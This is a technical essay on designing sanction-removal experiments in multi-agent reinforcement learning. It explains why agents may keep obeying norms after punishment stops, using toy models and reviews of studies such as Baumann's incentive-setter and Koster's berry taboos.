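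Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. The rotten berry lowers the average, so compliance looks better than average and the agent complies even more. An agent with no norm weight can therefore commit fewer violations after the sanctions stop, which an experimenter might mistake for norm internalization.

In one of their simulations, three actions were worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy started with a 1 percent probability of choosing the best. Ordinary policy gradient needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. They also varied the gap between the best action and the one the policy favored, from 0.5 down to 0.01. The escape time grew faster than 1/gap, whereas in the two-action formula it is proportional to 1/Δ. Norms that forbid an action only slightly better than the compliant one could therefore outlast their sanctions by more than the toy agent suggests.

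Delays can also compound across a game. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a world with many states and three actions. In its later states, the score of the best action keeps falling until learning in earlier states has advanced far enough, and the total time can be exponentially long. This is a worst case built for a proof, and it does not apply to the one-state toy agent. But berry worlds have many states, and an agent may have to relearn the value of both walking toward red berries and eating them.

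Mei and Osband's remedy shows that recovery from earlier training depends heavily on the learning rule. They scale each contribution to the update by a gate that depends on the action's advantage and rarity, so that rare actions with poor results have little influence. To test it, they trained a neural network to give every image of a handwritten digit the same wrong label for 1 to 10,000 steps, then rewarded correct answers for 10,000 steps. The final error increased with the length of the wrong training under ordinary policy gradient, but was about the same for every length under the gated rule.

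The two sets of networks had the same wrong training and then received identical rewards, so neither factor can explain why the old behavior lasted longer in one set. The test involved a single learner and no sanctions, and the wrong training used labels instead of rewards. Even so, the result undermines the idea that the duration of compliance measures how strongly an agent holds a norm, because changing only the learning rule can change the duration.

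### Severity and length of punishment

The formula for the probability-adjusting agent also applies to training under sanctions. While the sanctions last, violating earns the toy agent 2 less than complying, so p falls at the rate 2ηp²(1 − p)². An agent that starts at one half needs about 5,400 punished updates to reach 1 percent, and then about 10,800 unpunished ones to return to one half. In this model, the return always takes as long as the punished training, multiplied by the loss from violating under sanctions and divided by the gain from violating afterwards. An agent can therefore comply for twice as long after the sanctions as it trained under them and still have a norm weight of zero.

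A harsher sanction lengthens the lag by lowering ε. If the sanction were 11 instead of 3, violating would lower the agent's reward by 10, and unlearning would take ten times as long as the training. This effect depends partly on the assumption that punished training always lasts equally long. If each run instead stopped when violations fell to 1 percent, every agent would have the same ε, and a harsher sanction would change the length of training but not the lag.

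For a Q-learner that explores at a fixed rate, severity matters less. With a sanction of 30, ten times the original, it needs 33 unpunished bites instead of 11. But many Q-learners explore more when their estimates are close together. Suppose the toy agent chooses by applying softmax to its estimates with a temperature of 0.5 (a higher temperature makes choices more random). With a sanction of 3, its estimates differ by 2, and it tries the forbidden berry about once in 56 choices. With a sanction of 6, they differ by 5, and it tries the berry about once in 22,000. Doubling the penalty multiplies the wait for the first unpunished bite by about 400.

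### Entropy bonuses

Some agents are trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out action probabilities and shortens the lag in two ways. With a bonus weight of 0.5, the toy agent's p cannot settle below about 1.8 percent while the sanctions last, because at that point the bonus offsets the loss from violating. Once the sanctions end, the bonus and the berry's extra point both push p upward, and p reaches one half in about 2,700 updates. An agent that starts from the same 1.8 percent without a bonus takes about 6,300.

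Simulations show an effect in the same direction. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a badly initialized policy spent about 8 million iterations near a poor choice, and an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.2 made convergence significantly faster. The bonus also changes the agent's objective, as Mei and Osband point out. With the bonus, the toy agent eventually eats the forbidden berry only 88 percent of the time. The bonus keeps the other 12 percent of its choices compliant indefinitely, regardless of the norm.

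### Old data and shrinking step sizes

Some agents keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. After the switch-off, the buffer still holds many bites that were punished. Suppose it contains the toy agent's last 10,000 choices, and the agent trains on them often enough for its estimate to match the average reward of the forbidden bites in the buffer. That average passes 4 only when two thirds of those bites are unpunished. With steady exploration, this takes about 6,700 choices instead of 440. A small buffer can make compliance fade faster, because the agent trains on each new bite several times and soon discards the old ones.

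Designers also often reduce the step size during training to settle the policy. If the probability-adjusting agent starts at ε = 0.01 and keeps a step size of 0.01, it reaches a violation rate of one half in 10,800 updates. If its step size instead shrinks steadily to zero over 20,000 updates, its violation rate reaches only about 16 percent and would stay there if training continued at a step size of zero. Exploration schedules can have a similar effect, because an agent that explores widely early in training and hardly at all later will have few unpunished violations to learn from if the sanctions end late.

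### Clipping and outdated predictions

Clipping limits how far one batch of experience can change an agent. In proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method, a common setting removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20 percent of its previous value. An action at 1 percent can then rise to about 1.2 percent in one batch, while an action at 50 percent can reach 60 percent. Growing by 20 percent per batch, a violation rate of 1 percent would still pass 50 percent after 22 batches. Clipping therefore slows the loss of compliance much less than the shortage of violations does, at least in the toy case.

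Other forms of clipping limit large errors directly. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cap the size of each gradient and use a loss function that gives outliers less weight. Both are sensible precautions against noise, but an unpunished violation is also an outlier for an agent with a long history of punishment, so they may reduce the influence of the one observation that could correct its estimate.

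An outdated value estimate can even make an unpunished violation reinforce compliance. In many games the sanction arrives some moments after the offence, so the agent learns to assign a low value to the situation just after a bite. Suppose the toy agent values that situation at −3. When it eats the forbidden berry after the sanctions have ended, it receives 5, adds the predicted −3, and scores the bite as worth 2. That is less than the permitted berry's 4, so the update makes another violation less likely. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the agent again needs eleven unpunished bites before the score passes 4, and until then each one pushes its policy further toward the permitted berry.

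Agents that use the actual rewards from several steps, instead of relying on the prediction, avoid part of this problem. Weng and Lee's agents use the rewards from five steps where they can, which would help with a sanction that used to arrive within that time. Like many Q-learners, they also compute their predictions from a separate copy of the network that they update only at intervals, which adds further delay.

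### Shared networks and loss of plasticity

In deep reinforcement learning, one set of weights handles many situations, so learning in one situation can change behavior in another. This sometimes speeds up unlearning. If a dozen toy agents share one table of estimates, each agent's unpunished bites update the estimates for all of them, so the group reaches eleven such bites after about 37 choices per agent instead of 440.

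Sharing can also block unlearning completely. Mei and Osband describe a learner that must use the same action probability in two equally common states. The action earns 10 in one state and loses 100 in the other, and ordinary policy gradient drives its probability to zero in both. They devised the example to show a limit of their gated rule, which settles on a compromise instead, but it also applies to norms. Suppose punishers patrol only the southern half of the berry map, and the network cannot tell north from south. Eating a red berry gains 1 in the north and loses 2 in the south, so an agent that spends equal time in each half does best to refuse red berries everywhere. However much it trains, it will keep complying in the north for as long as the southern patrols continue.

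Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. The toy agent cannot illustrate this because it has only one or two numbers to adjust. An agent with this problem would be slow to return to red berries even if it ate them often, and it should also be slow to learn unrelated tasks. Slow learning on both would suggest that the cause is the network as a whole rather than anything specific to the norm.

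### Exploration and changing rewards in groups

More exploration speeds up unlearning for a single learner, but in a group it also changes what the other agents experience. Weng and Lee had 900 agents on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors, with one shared Q-network and no sanctions. With more exploration during training, cooperation collapsed, most severely where the payoffs strongly favored defection. The estimated values of cooperating and defecting moved closer together, and the network represented the two behaviors less distinctly.

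Weng and Lee argue that neither the payoffs nor unstable learning alone explains the collapse. They attribute it to the shared network and to how little each agent observes. Cooperation held up better when they split the agents into ten groups with separate networks, or let the agents observe how far training had progressed and how much exploration was going on. If an experimenter increases exploration after the sanctions end, compliance may therefore collapse for a reason other than the agents discovering that violating pays. Making each agent take the forbidden action a fixed number of times is a cleaner way to show them what violating now pays.

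Changes in the task rewards can also end cooperation while the incentives remain in place. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) study agents that reward or penalize one another. One existing method, in which agents learn what incentives to give, achieves high cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma but loses it when the payoffs are on a different scale, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Their own method bases the incentives on differences between the agents' rewards and maintains cooperation. A fixed sanction is fragile because it doesn't grow with the rewards. If both of the toy agent's berries become four times as rewarding, the forbidden one offers a gain of 4, which exceeds the sanction of 3, so violating becomes the best response while the punishment is still in place.

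The scale of the rewards also affects the lag after removal, but only for some learners. If every reward and sanction in the toy example were ten times as large, the Q-learner would still need eleven unpunished bites. The probability-adjusting agent, starting from the same ε, would return to the forbidden berry ten times as fast, because its updates are proportional to Δ. If compliance lasted longer in a game with small rewards than in one with large rewards, an experimenter would have to allow for this effect before concluding anything about the norm.

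## Removing the sanction and watching what the agents do

A sanction-removal probe trains agents under sanctions until they comply, withdraws the sanctions, and measures how often the agents break the norm afterwards. In the berry scene, the experimenter switches off the punishment and changes nothing else. In practice, the experimenter must decide when the agents comply reliably enough to begin, which part of the punishment to remove, what the agents can find out about the removal, and whether they keep learning. Lasting compliance can mean different things depending on these decisions.

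### Training to stable compliance

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) studies social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all of them do. Standard, independently trained learners often failed to cooperate even when they were given an action that punishes others.

The experimenter therefore has to confirm that the agents comply because of the sanctions, and can check this by training a second group without them. If the second group also leaves the red berries alone, perhaps because the bushes are too far away, the experimenter will learn nothing about the norm by removing the sanctions from the first group.

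A violation count that has stayed at zero for a while is weak evidence of stability, because the starting violation rate ε can keep falling long after the count stops changing. An agent that commits no violations in 1,000 choices could have a true rate as high as 0.3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval) or far lower. The decay formula for the toy agent that adjusts its probabilities gives a lag of about 34,000 updates at a rate of 0.3 percent and about 335,000 at 0.03 percent. Many agents output action probabilities, so the experimenter can avoid the problem by placing the agent next to a red berry and reading off its probability of eating the berry.

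When removing the sanction, the experimenter should save the agents' weights, replay buffer, step size and exploration rate. Saving the weights alone isn't enough, because an empty buffer or a reset step size would itself change how fast compliance fades. Several runs can then continue from the same saved state, one without sanctions, one with sanctions still in force, and one with frozen weights. Because these runs share a history and an exploration rate, later differences between them come from the treatment or from chance.

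### Choosing what to remove

The simplest change is to set the penalty to zero. Other agents still fire at an offender, but being hit carries no penalty. If the sanction has several effects, all of them must be removed. In Vinitsky and colleagues' game, cancelling only the loss of points would leave a penalty in place, because a second hit also takes the agent out of play, and it cannot eat while it is out.

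Setting the penalty to zero leaves the agents' surroundings almost unchanged, so any change in behavior is easy to attribute to the payoffs. It also leaves the agents with very little evidence that the penalty is gone until one of them breaks the norm.

Removing the enforcers removes the penalty, but with half the agents gone it also leaves more berries for the rest, which may change Δ, the gain from violating. The remaining agents also see fewer others nearby. If they start eating red berries at once, they had probably learned to comply only when others were nearby. If they don't, they may be applying a habit learned around others to a new situation. Replacing the enforcers with agents that forage in the same way but never punish keeps the competition for berries roughly constant.

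A third option is to hide violations. Suppose a berry agent changes color for a while after eating a red berry, and the others use the color to decide whom to punish. If the experimenter stops the color change, the punishers may give up, or they may punish agents at random. Random punishment makes violating worthwhile even though sanctions continue. If the toy agent receives the penalty of 3 with probability q whatever it eats, both berries lose 3q in value and the forbidden one is still worth 1 more. An agent that keeps complying may not have learned that the punishment it sees and receives no longer depends on what it eats.

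The experimenter can also manipulate a signal that sanctions exist, such as a light that is on whenever the punishers are active. Switching off the light while keeping the penalty shows whether compliance depends on the signal. Keeping the light on while cancelling the penalty changes the payoffs without warning the agents. Both tests require agents that have trained with the light on and with it off, because otherwise they have had no reason to learn what it means.

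For language-model agents, the signal may be a sentence in their instructions. Ye and Steinhardt write the norms into the agents' prompts. If the reporting system in their simulations were disabled, the agents would still have a written instruction to comply, and an agent that kept complying might only be following it.

Ye and Steinhardt's penalty also removes agents from the competition. They fine-tuned or prompted half of each population to misbehave, and in the fishing simulation, even the simplest enforcement mechanism removed fine-tuned bad agents faster than good ones. If an experimenter then switched enforcement off, the group might break fewer rules than it did at the start, even if no individual had changed. The experimenter can avoid this confusion by putting the removed agents back or tracking each agent separately.

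### Deciding whether to tell the agents

If the experimenter doesn't tell the agents that the sanction is gone, they can find out only by violating the norm. The probe is then a fair test of how long compliance lasts in practice but a poor test of internalization. Telling the agents removes much of the delay in finding out, provided they can understand the message and believe it.

A language model can read an announcement that the sanction is gone, but the wording matters. If told "The rule no longer applies," even an agent that values the norm may stop complying because it concludes that the norm has gone. "The rule still applies, but nobody will penalize violations" removes only the threat. The agent may also doubt the announcement or suspect a test. If it continues to comply, the experimenter needs some evidence of what it believed, such as its answers to questions about the payoffs.

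The toy Q-learner cannot read a notice that the sanction has ended. The nearest equivalent is to make it eat the eleven unpunished berries that reverse its preference. An experimenter can also train agents on what the light means, then switch it off to signal the change.

### Frozen weights or continued training

If the weights are frozen, the outcome of the basic probe is known in advance. The agent's action probabilities cannot change if its policy has no memory and removing the sanction does not alter what it observes. An agent with an ε of 1 percent will eat the forbidden berry in 1 percent of its choices, however many the experimenter records. This is true whatever its norm weight, so its continued compliance is not evidence of internalization.

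Frozen evaluation is still useful for other purposes. It lets the experimenter estimate ε without further learning affecting the estimate. The experimenter can also test which cues an agent relies on, for example by placing the same frozen agent next to a red berry with and without another agent watching.

If training continues after the sanction is removed, an agent can respond to the new payoffs, but unlearning the norm takes time. Compliance after 5,000 updates is not evidence of internalization if the agent would need 10,000 to unlearn the norm anyway. The experimenter therefore has to estimate this delay for the particular learner and continue training well beyond it. If the agent still complies when the run ends, the length of the run is only a lower bound on how long compliance lasts.

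The result also depends on which agents keep learning. If they all do, the punishers may stop firing and the foragers may adjust to one another, so the gain from violating the norm can change during the measurement. An experimenter can keep one agent's payoffs steady by training only that agent and freezing the others, but a group in which every agent adapts may behave differently.

During continued training, exploration causes some violations that don't reflect the agent's preferences. Saving a copy of the agent at regular intervals and testing each copy with exploration turned off gives a cleaner record of how those preferences change. It is also important to count violations as a share of opportunities, because an offender that the sanction used to take out of play now keeps moving and encounters more red berries.

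### A switch-off experiment from 2018

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) ran an early version of the probe with continued training. Two learners repeatedly played a game in which each chose to cooperate or defect. Each learner had one adjustable parameter, which set its probability of cooperating through the same softmax rule as the toy agent. Both started with a 25 percent chance of cooperating and used a step size of 0.01.

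A third program, the incentive-setter, observed the two learners' actions and could add or subtract up to 3 from each one's reward. Its objective was to raise their total reward, and it chose incentives by predicting how they would change the learners' next update. It began by rewarding cooperation. Once the learners cooperated most of the time, punishing the rare defections took smaller incentives overall, so it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation. The incentives it gave shrank toward zero as defections became rarer, so by the time it was switched off, it acted mostly through the threat of punishment.

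The learners trained for 4,000 episodes with the incentive-setter and another 4,000 without it. For comparison, Baumann and colleagues also trained learners for 4,000 episodes with no incentive-setter. They ran each condition ten times in three games. The table shows the gain from defecting in each game and the average probability that both learners cooperated, with standard deviations across runs for the last row.

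| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting if the other cooperates | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Gain from defecting if the other defects | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mutual cooperation without an incentive-setter | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With an incentive-setter, after 4,000 episodes | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more episodes without it | 0.48% (±0.4) | 53.8% (±29.4) | 99.6% (±0.0) |

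Baumann and colleagues explain the differences using Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies where no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in Stag Hunt but not in the other two games. The researchers do not claim that any learner internalized a norm, and with fixed reward functions none could have done so in the strict sense.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always pays 1 point more than cooperating, and mutual cooperation almost disappeared. Some of the unlearning was slow, however. In this game the learners' expected total reward equals 2 plus twice the sum of their probabilities of cooperating. After the switch-off the total averaged 2.60, so the average learner still cooperated in about 15 percent of episodes. The total also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.69. Combined with the low rate of mutual cooperation,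 this implies that in at least one run, one learner still cooperated more than half the time although its partner had largely stopped.

These figures are calculated from the published averages. They show why a probe should report each agent's compliance separately, because joint compliance falls to near zero as soon as one of the two agents stops following the norm.

The collapse was also faster than the toy agent's decay formula predicts. With the same step size and starting point, the formula gives a lag of about 16,000 updates before a learner defects half the time. Most of these learners reached that point within 4,000 episodes, so their training must have moved faster than the formula's plain gradient steps. An experimenter who relied on the formula would have expected almost full compliance at the end of the run.

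Chicken gave the least settled result. If the other learner nearly always cooperates, defecting gains only 0.5, half as much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a learner has a weaker reason to change. Once one learner defects more than a third of the time, the other does better by cooperating. Learners that never had an incentive-setter ended up with one cooperating nearly always and the other hardly ever. The average of 53.8 percent and its very wide spread probably reflect runs at different stages of moving toward that outcome. A longer run would show whether mutual cooperation continues to fall.

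Cooperation in Stag Hunt survived the switch-off completely, but this isn't evidence of internalization. Defecting against a cooperator loses 1, so cooperation is a best response to cooperation and sustains itself without the incentive-setter. A probe can reveal a norm weight only if, once the sanctions are gone, breaking the norm earns more reward than following it.

The condition without an incentive-setter is also a poor baseline for Stag Hunt. Learners that never had an incentive-setter reached mutual defection, while learners with identical rewards kept cooperating after 4,000 episodes of incentives had ended. The incentives had a lasting effect by moving the learners to a different starting point, without changing their values. A third set of runs, with the incentive-setter active for all 8,000 episodes, would have made it possible to separate the effect of removing it from the effect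 of further training.

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, his thesis, presents the same results again, so it does not count as a replication.

### Adapting without a weight update

Baumann and colleagues' learners had no memory and could change only through training. Agents with memory adapt quickly within an episode and slowly through training. Recurrent networks carry this memory in an internal state, and language models use the text in their context.

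A toy example shows when an agent would learn to do this. Suppose that each episode contains 100 choices, and that sanctions are either on or off for the whole episode. The agent can test whether they are on by eating one forbidden berry. If it is penalized, it loses 2 compared with complying, and it eats permitted berries from then on. If it isn't, it eats forbidden berries for the rest of the episode and gains 100. When half the training episodes are free of sanctions, testing gains an average of 49 per episode. Testing stops being worthwhile when fewer than about one episode in 50 is free of sanctions.

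An agent that always trained under sanctions has no incentive to learn to test whether violations are punished. If researchers freeze its policy and remove the sanctions, it may comply through every episode even though its norm weight is zero. An agent with the same reward function that trained on a mixture of episodes with and without sanctions would stop complying after one unpunished bite.

Experiments on repeated games support the idea that within-episode adaptation depends on variety in training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds. One agent trained only against a wide range of simple, fixed strategies. Nothing identified the opponent, so the agent had to infer the opponent's strategy from its moves. When tested against particular opponents, this agent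 moved toward the best response within the episode.

They then froze the agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's readiness to adapt. It got the frozen agent to cooperate on unfair terms and took a larger share of the reward. So a frozen agent can still change its behavior enough for another agent to steer it.

Weis and colleagues also removed the agents' reasons to adapt. They trained some agents only against another learning agent and gave others information identifying their opponent. In both groups, agents ended up defecting on each other, whereas agents trained against the full mixture learned to cooperate. None of these experiments involved sanctions, so we can only infer that an agent would learn to detect the end of punishment in the same way.

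Language-model agents can also change their behavior when they know the end is coming. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly set quantities, and a larger quantity for one reduces the other's profit. When the experimenters made one agent defect in round 6, the other retaliated by raising its quantity to 5, then returned to a cooperative 3.75 in the next round, after its opponent backed down. In the final round, when retaliation was no longer possible, an agent chose 5.25, the quantity that maximized its own profit. One agent had already moved up to 4.5 in round 9. If agents know when sanctions will end, compliance may begin to fall beforehand, and an experimenter who measures only after the sanctions end will miss part of the change.

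To detect adaptation within an episode, the experimenter has to record when each violation occurs in that episode. An agent whose memory resets between episodes may start each one by complying, discover that nobody punishes violations, and then violate the norm until the reset. In short episodes, the average violation rate could look like partial internalization. A plot of violations against the number of choices since the reset would show a regular rise. Context length matters for the same reason. Ye and Steinhardt's agents, for instance, keep only their five most recent rounds in context, so they soon lose direct evidence of whether an earlier violation was punished.

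### Cooperation with and without punishment in Avalon-M1

Both clocks appear in an experiment on a much larger model. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as an organization. Copies of the model act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and all learn from one shared reward. The researchers saved checkpoints during training and tested them on games that the model had not been explicitly trained on.

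One was a public-goods game, in which agents decide how much of their endowment to contribute to the common good. Contributing helps the group, but each agent has an incentive to leave it to the others. When the game included a stage for punishing other players, every version of the model contributed between 94 and 97 percent of its endowment on average. Without that stage, the average contribution was about half the endowment for the version at training step 50, 81 percent at step 100, 31 percent at step 150 and about half at step 200.

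Contributions also changed within games. Agents in every version contributed generously at first, but from step 150 onward their contributions tended to fall as the rounds went by. In 71 percent of these games nobody contributed in the last round, compared with 23 percent at step 100. The weights were fixed during each game, so the agents must have been reacting to the earlier rounds or to the approaching end.

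The experiment compares games with punishment to games without it, but never withdraws punishment from agents that have experienced it. It supports the conclusion that this model's generosity depends on enforcement, at least in its later versions. It cannot show what agents that contribute 95 percent under threat of punishment would do once the threat was removed. They might stop contributing immediately, or continue because each expects the others to. To find out, Zarov and colleagues could remove the punishment stage after several rounds and compare the later rounds with both existing conditions.

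Their results also show why a probe with continued training needs parallel runs. Between steps 100 and 150, contributions in the game without punishment fell by 50 percentage points, although its rules stayed the same. If an experimenter had disabled punishment at step 100 and tested the model at step 150, some or all of the drop could have come from what the model learned on other tasks. Testing a frozen copy from step 100 under the same conditions would help separate the effect of that learning from the effect of removing punishment.

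In another of the games, agents fished from a shared stock and could report one another to an authority. They asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every stage of training and never reported one another. If an experimenter removed the authority and nothing changed, the agents might have internalized the quota, or the authority might never have influenced them. Telling these apart would also require a version of the game with no authority from the start.

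### Other experiments that withdraw an incentive

Experiments that remove a penalty or incentive partway through are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Studies of punishment more often compare separate populations. For example, in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) trained groups with different combinations of punishment, reputation and partner choice. Groups in which both the victims of defection and third parties could punish reached the highest level of cooperation, in the fewest episodes. This shows which mechanisms establish cooperation, but not how long cooperation would last after they were removed.

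In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) studied an incentive that should disappear on its own. In their version of Stag Hunt, two players earn 2 each by hunting together, while foraging earns 1 whatever the other does. A player who hunts alone loses between 2 and 10, depending on the version. Each player can also give the other some of its reward, which can make hunting less risky for the other. Wang and colleagues proved that in a one-shot game nobody gives anything at a pure-strategy equilibrium, and that adding gifts creates no new pure-strategy equilibria. Gifts can therefore guide learners toward hunting together and then drop out of use.

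Removing the option to give would not disturb such an equilibrium, so the hunters' persistence would not be evidence about their values. Wang and colleagues note that in repeated games, however, one agent's policy can depend on receiving a gift. Removing gifts from such a game could change behavior even if gifts had become rare.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which punishment is withdrawn. Ten simulated agents harvest a resource that regrows between rounds. They can inspect one another and, at a loss to themselves, punish anyone who takes more than an agreed cap. When the experimenters disabled punishment at round 15, cooperation declined. In the control runs, punishment continued. Most of the paper concerns language models, but this test used agents with simple programmed rules to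 check that the simulation reproduced a known result from studies of people.

These agents learn by imitation. An agent occasionally meets another at random and may copy its harvesting effort and preferred cap, and is more likely to do so if the other has earned more. An agent can therefore learn to overharvest from a successful violator without first breaking the norm itself, so it doesn't face the shortage of evidence that keeps the toy agent compliant. The speed of decline depends partly on how often agents meet and copy one another.

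Gupta and colleagues call an agent's preferred cap its "internalized view of appropriate behavior", but an agent readily replaces that cap with the cap of another agent that earns more, so it is not a norm weight. The group's cap is the median of the members' proposals in each round, so it can also change. If agents propose higher caps after punishment ends, harvests can grow while few agents exceed the current limit. In such an environment, experimenters should also count violations of the cap that was in force when punishment stopped.

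Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver experiment has the most useful set of controls. They compared their modified agent with one whose caregiver stayed, and with a standard agent that had no learned internal reward. The first comparison shows how much the caregiver's withdrawal changed behavior, and the second shows how long the behavior lasts without an internal reward to maintain it. A berry experiment could use the same controls with penalties, provided that the standard agent eats enough red berries after the penalties end to discover that the berries are safe.

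## Other reasons why compliance outlasts the sanction

Suppose an experimenter ends the sanctions in the berry scene and makes each agent eat enough red berries to learn the reward they now give. When the agents can choose freely again, they still avoid the red berries. Their reward functions are fixed, so their norm weight is zero and they have not internalized the norm. Slow unlearning doesn't explain the avoidance either, because they have already learned the new reward.

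This can happen because violating may not pay even after the experimenter switches something off. Let s be the size of the penalty and p the extra probability of receiving it that a violation still brings. Then

net gain from a violation = Δ − ps.

For the toy agent after a clean switch-off, this is 1 − 0 = 1. But Δ can be negative, either because the other agents' compliance makes complying the better choice or because the norm protects the agent from harm. The punishers may also still be active, which keeps p above zero. Or Δ may be positive but so small that an agent with no norm weight can keep complying for longer than anyone is likely to run the experiment.

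### Compliance that depends on the other agents

In Baumann and colleagues' Stag Hunt, cooperation survived after the incentives were switched off because defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating. Norms that coordinate a group often sustain themselves in this way, although sometimes only part of the norm does.

Allelopathic Harvest, one of the two games that Vinitsky and colleagues used, is an example. Sixteen agents share 384 sites that grow red, green or blue berries, and an agent can replant a site in another color. Half the agents earn 2 points from a red berry and 1 from any other, and the other half favor green in the same way. Each site grows berries at a rate proportional to the number of sites of its color, so a color's total yield is proportional to the square of that number. A field of one color therefore yields three times as much as an even split among the three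 colors.

Once red is far enough ahead of green, even agents that prefer green have no reason to replant red sites as green, whether or not anyone punishes them. Suppose a field has 200 red sites and 80 green ones, and an agent that values green berries twice as much as red ones eats an equal share of everything that grows. If it replants one red site as green, the red yield falls by 399 units (200² − 199²) and the green yield rises by 161, which is worth 322 to the agent, so it loses more than it gains. By this calculation, which uses the published growth rule but is not a published result, replanting benefits the agent only if green already has more than about half as many sites as red.

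The same arithmetic can protect a norm that no agent prefers, such as the blue that some of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups settled on. Punishment helped keep these groups on blue, but an agent that replanted a few sites in a mostly blue field would also have lowered its own harvest. The persistence of a norm is therefore weak evidence that any agent values it.

Replanting takes time an agent could spend eating, and all sixteen agents share the benefit, so an agent gains by leaving the work to others. If an experimenter disabled punishment in this game, fewer agents might plant, while those that still did might stick to the group's color. A researcher who counted only berries planted in the wrong color would record lasting compliance.

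Agents can also retaliate without using the official punishment. In a repeated game, a partner may answer one defection by defecting in later rounds, and the prospect of losing that partner's cooperation can make cooperating the best response. This threat remains after a punishment beam is disabled.

### A taboo on poison

A norm can also benefit the agent that follows it, regardless of what other agents do. The 2020 experiment that the berry scene comes from includes such a norm.

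In the version published in 2022, Koster and colleagues trained populations of 12 learners, each with its own neural network. Eight of the 12, chosen at random, played in each episode of 1,000 steps. Each berry was worth 4 points, and berries were so plentiful that the agents hardly competed for them. Berries of one color were poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate one, every berry it ate earned it 1 point instead of 4. No agent could see which agents were poisoned.

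Each agent can fire a beam that takes 35 points from its target and 20 from the agent that fires. Eating a taboo berry marks the eater by changing its color, which the other agents can see but the eater cannot. An agent that hits a marked violator receives 35 points, for a net reward of 15, and the hit removes the mark. Five populations had no taboo, 15 had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and another 15 had that taboo plus one on a harmless berry.

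The populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison in about a billion steps of training. Agents in both kinds of taboo population quickly came to spend less time poisoned than agents in the populations without one. After the early phase of learning, the taboo populations also earned more in total, even though every punishment destroyed reward.

The taboo on a harmless berry also had a temporary benefit. Koster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that groups with two taboos earned more than groups with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for testing ten periods. The researchers attribute the benefit to practice at punishing. The skill is the same for either berry, so a second taboo gives agents more violators to practice on, and agents learn to comply more easily when others punish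 well.

The order of events fits this account. Agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then hit more violators, and they ate fewer taboo berries as these punishments declined. Among the populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (correlation −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. These results concern how agents learn to enforce and comply with taboos. Koster and colleagues do not claim that their agents internalized either taboo, and they never withdrew the sanctions.

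If they had, they would avoid the poison without any taboo, even with no norm weight. Suppose an agent finds a berry every 10 steps and eats a poisonous one at step 100. From step 200 it loses 3 points on each of about 80 berries, or 240 points in all. Because the agents discount later rewards, that loss shrinks to about 11 points at the moment of the bite, which is still more than the 4 points the agent gets for eating the berry. If agents that understood this were trained under the poison taboo and kept to it after the sanctions ended, the experimenter would learn nothing about their norm weight.

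However, these agents might not have learned that the berry is poisonous, since the populations without a taboo never did. The delay makes this hard to learn. The agents train on 100-step stretches of play, and the poison takes 100 steps to act, so the loss usually falls outside the stretch that contains the bite. An agent can then connect the two only if its value estimate already reflects the coming harm. Also, an agent that eats every color will usually poison itself early in an episode, after which eating a second poisonous berry doesn't change its reward.

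Agents that had learned the taboo would be healthy most of the time, so a single poisonous berry would noticeably lower their later rewards. It is unclear whether that would be enough to keep them away from the poison. If it were not, they would gradually abandon a norm that benefits them. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a useful norm will last without sanctions, or that a norm that fades was useless.

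### A taboo on a harmless berry

The populations with two taboos allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could cancel the 35-point penalty, continue training, and record how often agents eat each forbidden berry. The same agents learned both taboos from the same punishers under the same penalty. Avoiding the harmless berry has no benefit once the penalty is gone, so if agents keep avoiding it, there must be another reason.

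The table gives the most plausible reading of each result. These are predictions for an experiment that Koster and colleagues did not run.

| After the penalty ends, agents … | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|
| return to the harmless berry but avoid the poison | The poison's effect on later rewards keeps them away from it |
| return to both at a similar pace | They unlearn both taboos, and the delayed harm has too little influence on what they learn |
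| keep avoiding both | They have not yet unlearned either taboo, or eating the berries gains them too little to matter |

Bites should again be measured as a share of opportunities, because a slow agent eats fewer berries of every color. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, an earlier manuscript of the published paper, suggest that agents may partly avoid poison in imprecise ways, such as moving more slowly.

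The bottom row of the table is a serious possibility because the harmless berry gives 4 points, the same as the permitted ones. An agent that passes it up loses only the extra time it takes to reach another berry, and berries are plentiful. If the agent earns 4 points every 10 steps and the detour takes one step, Δ is 0.4. When a permitted berry is equally close, Δ is zero.

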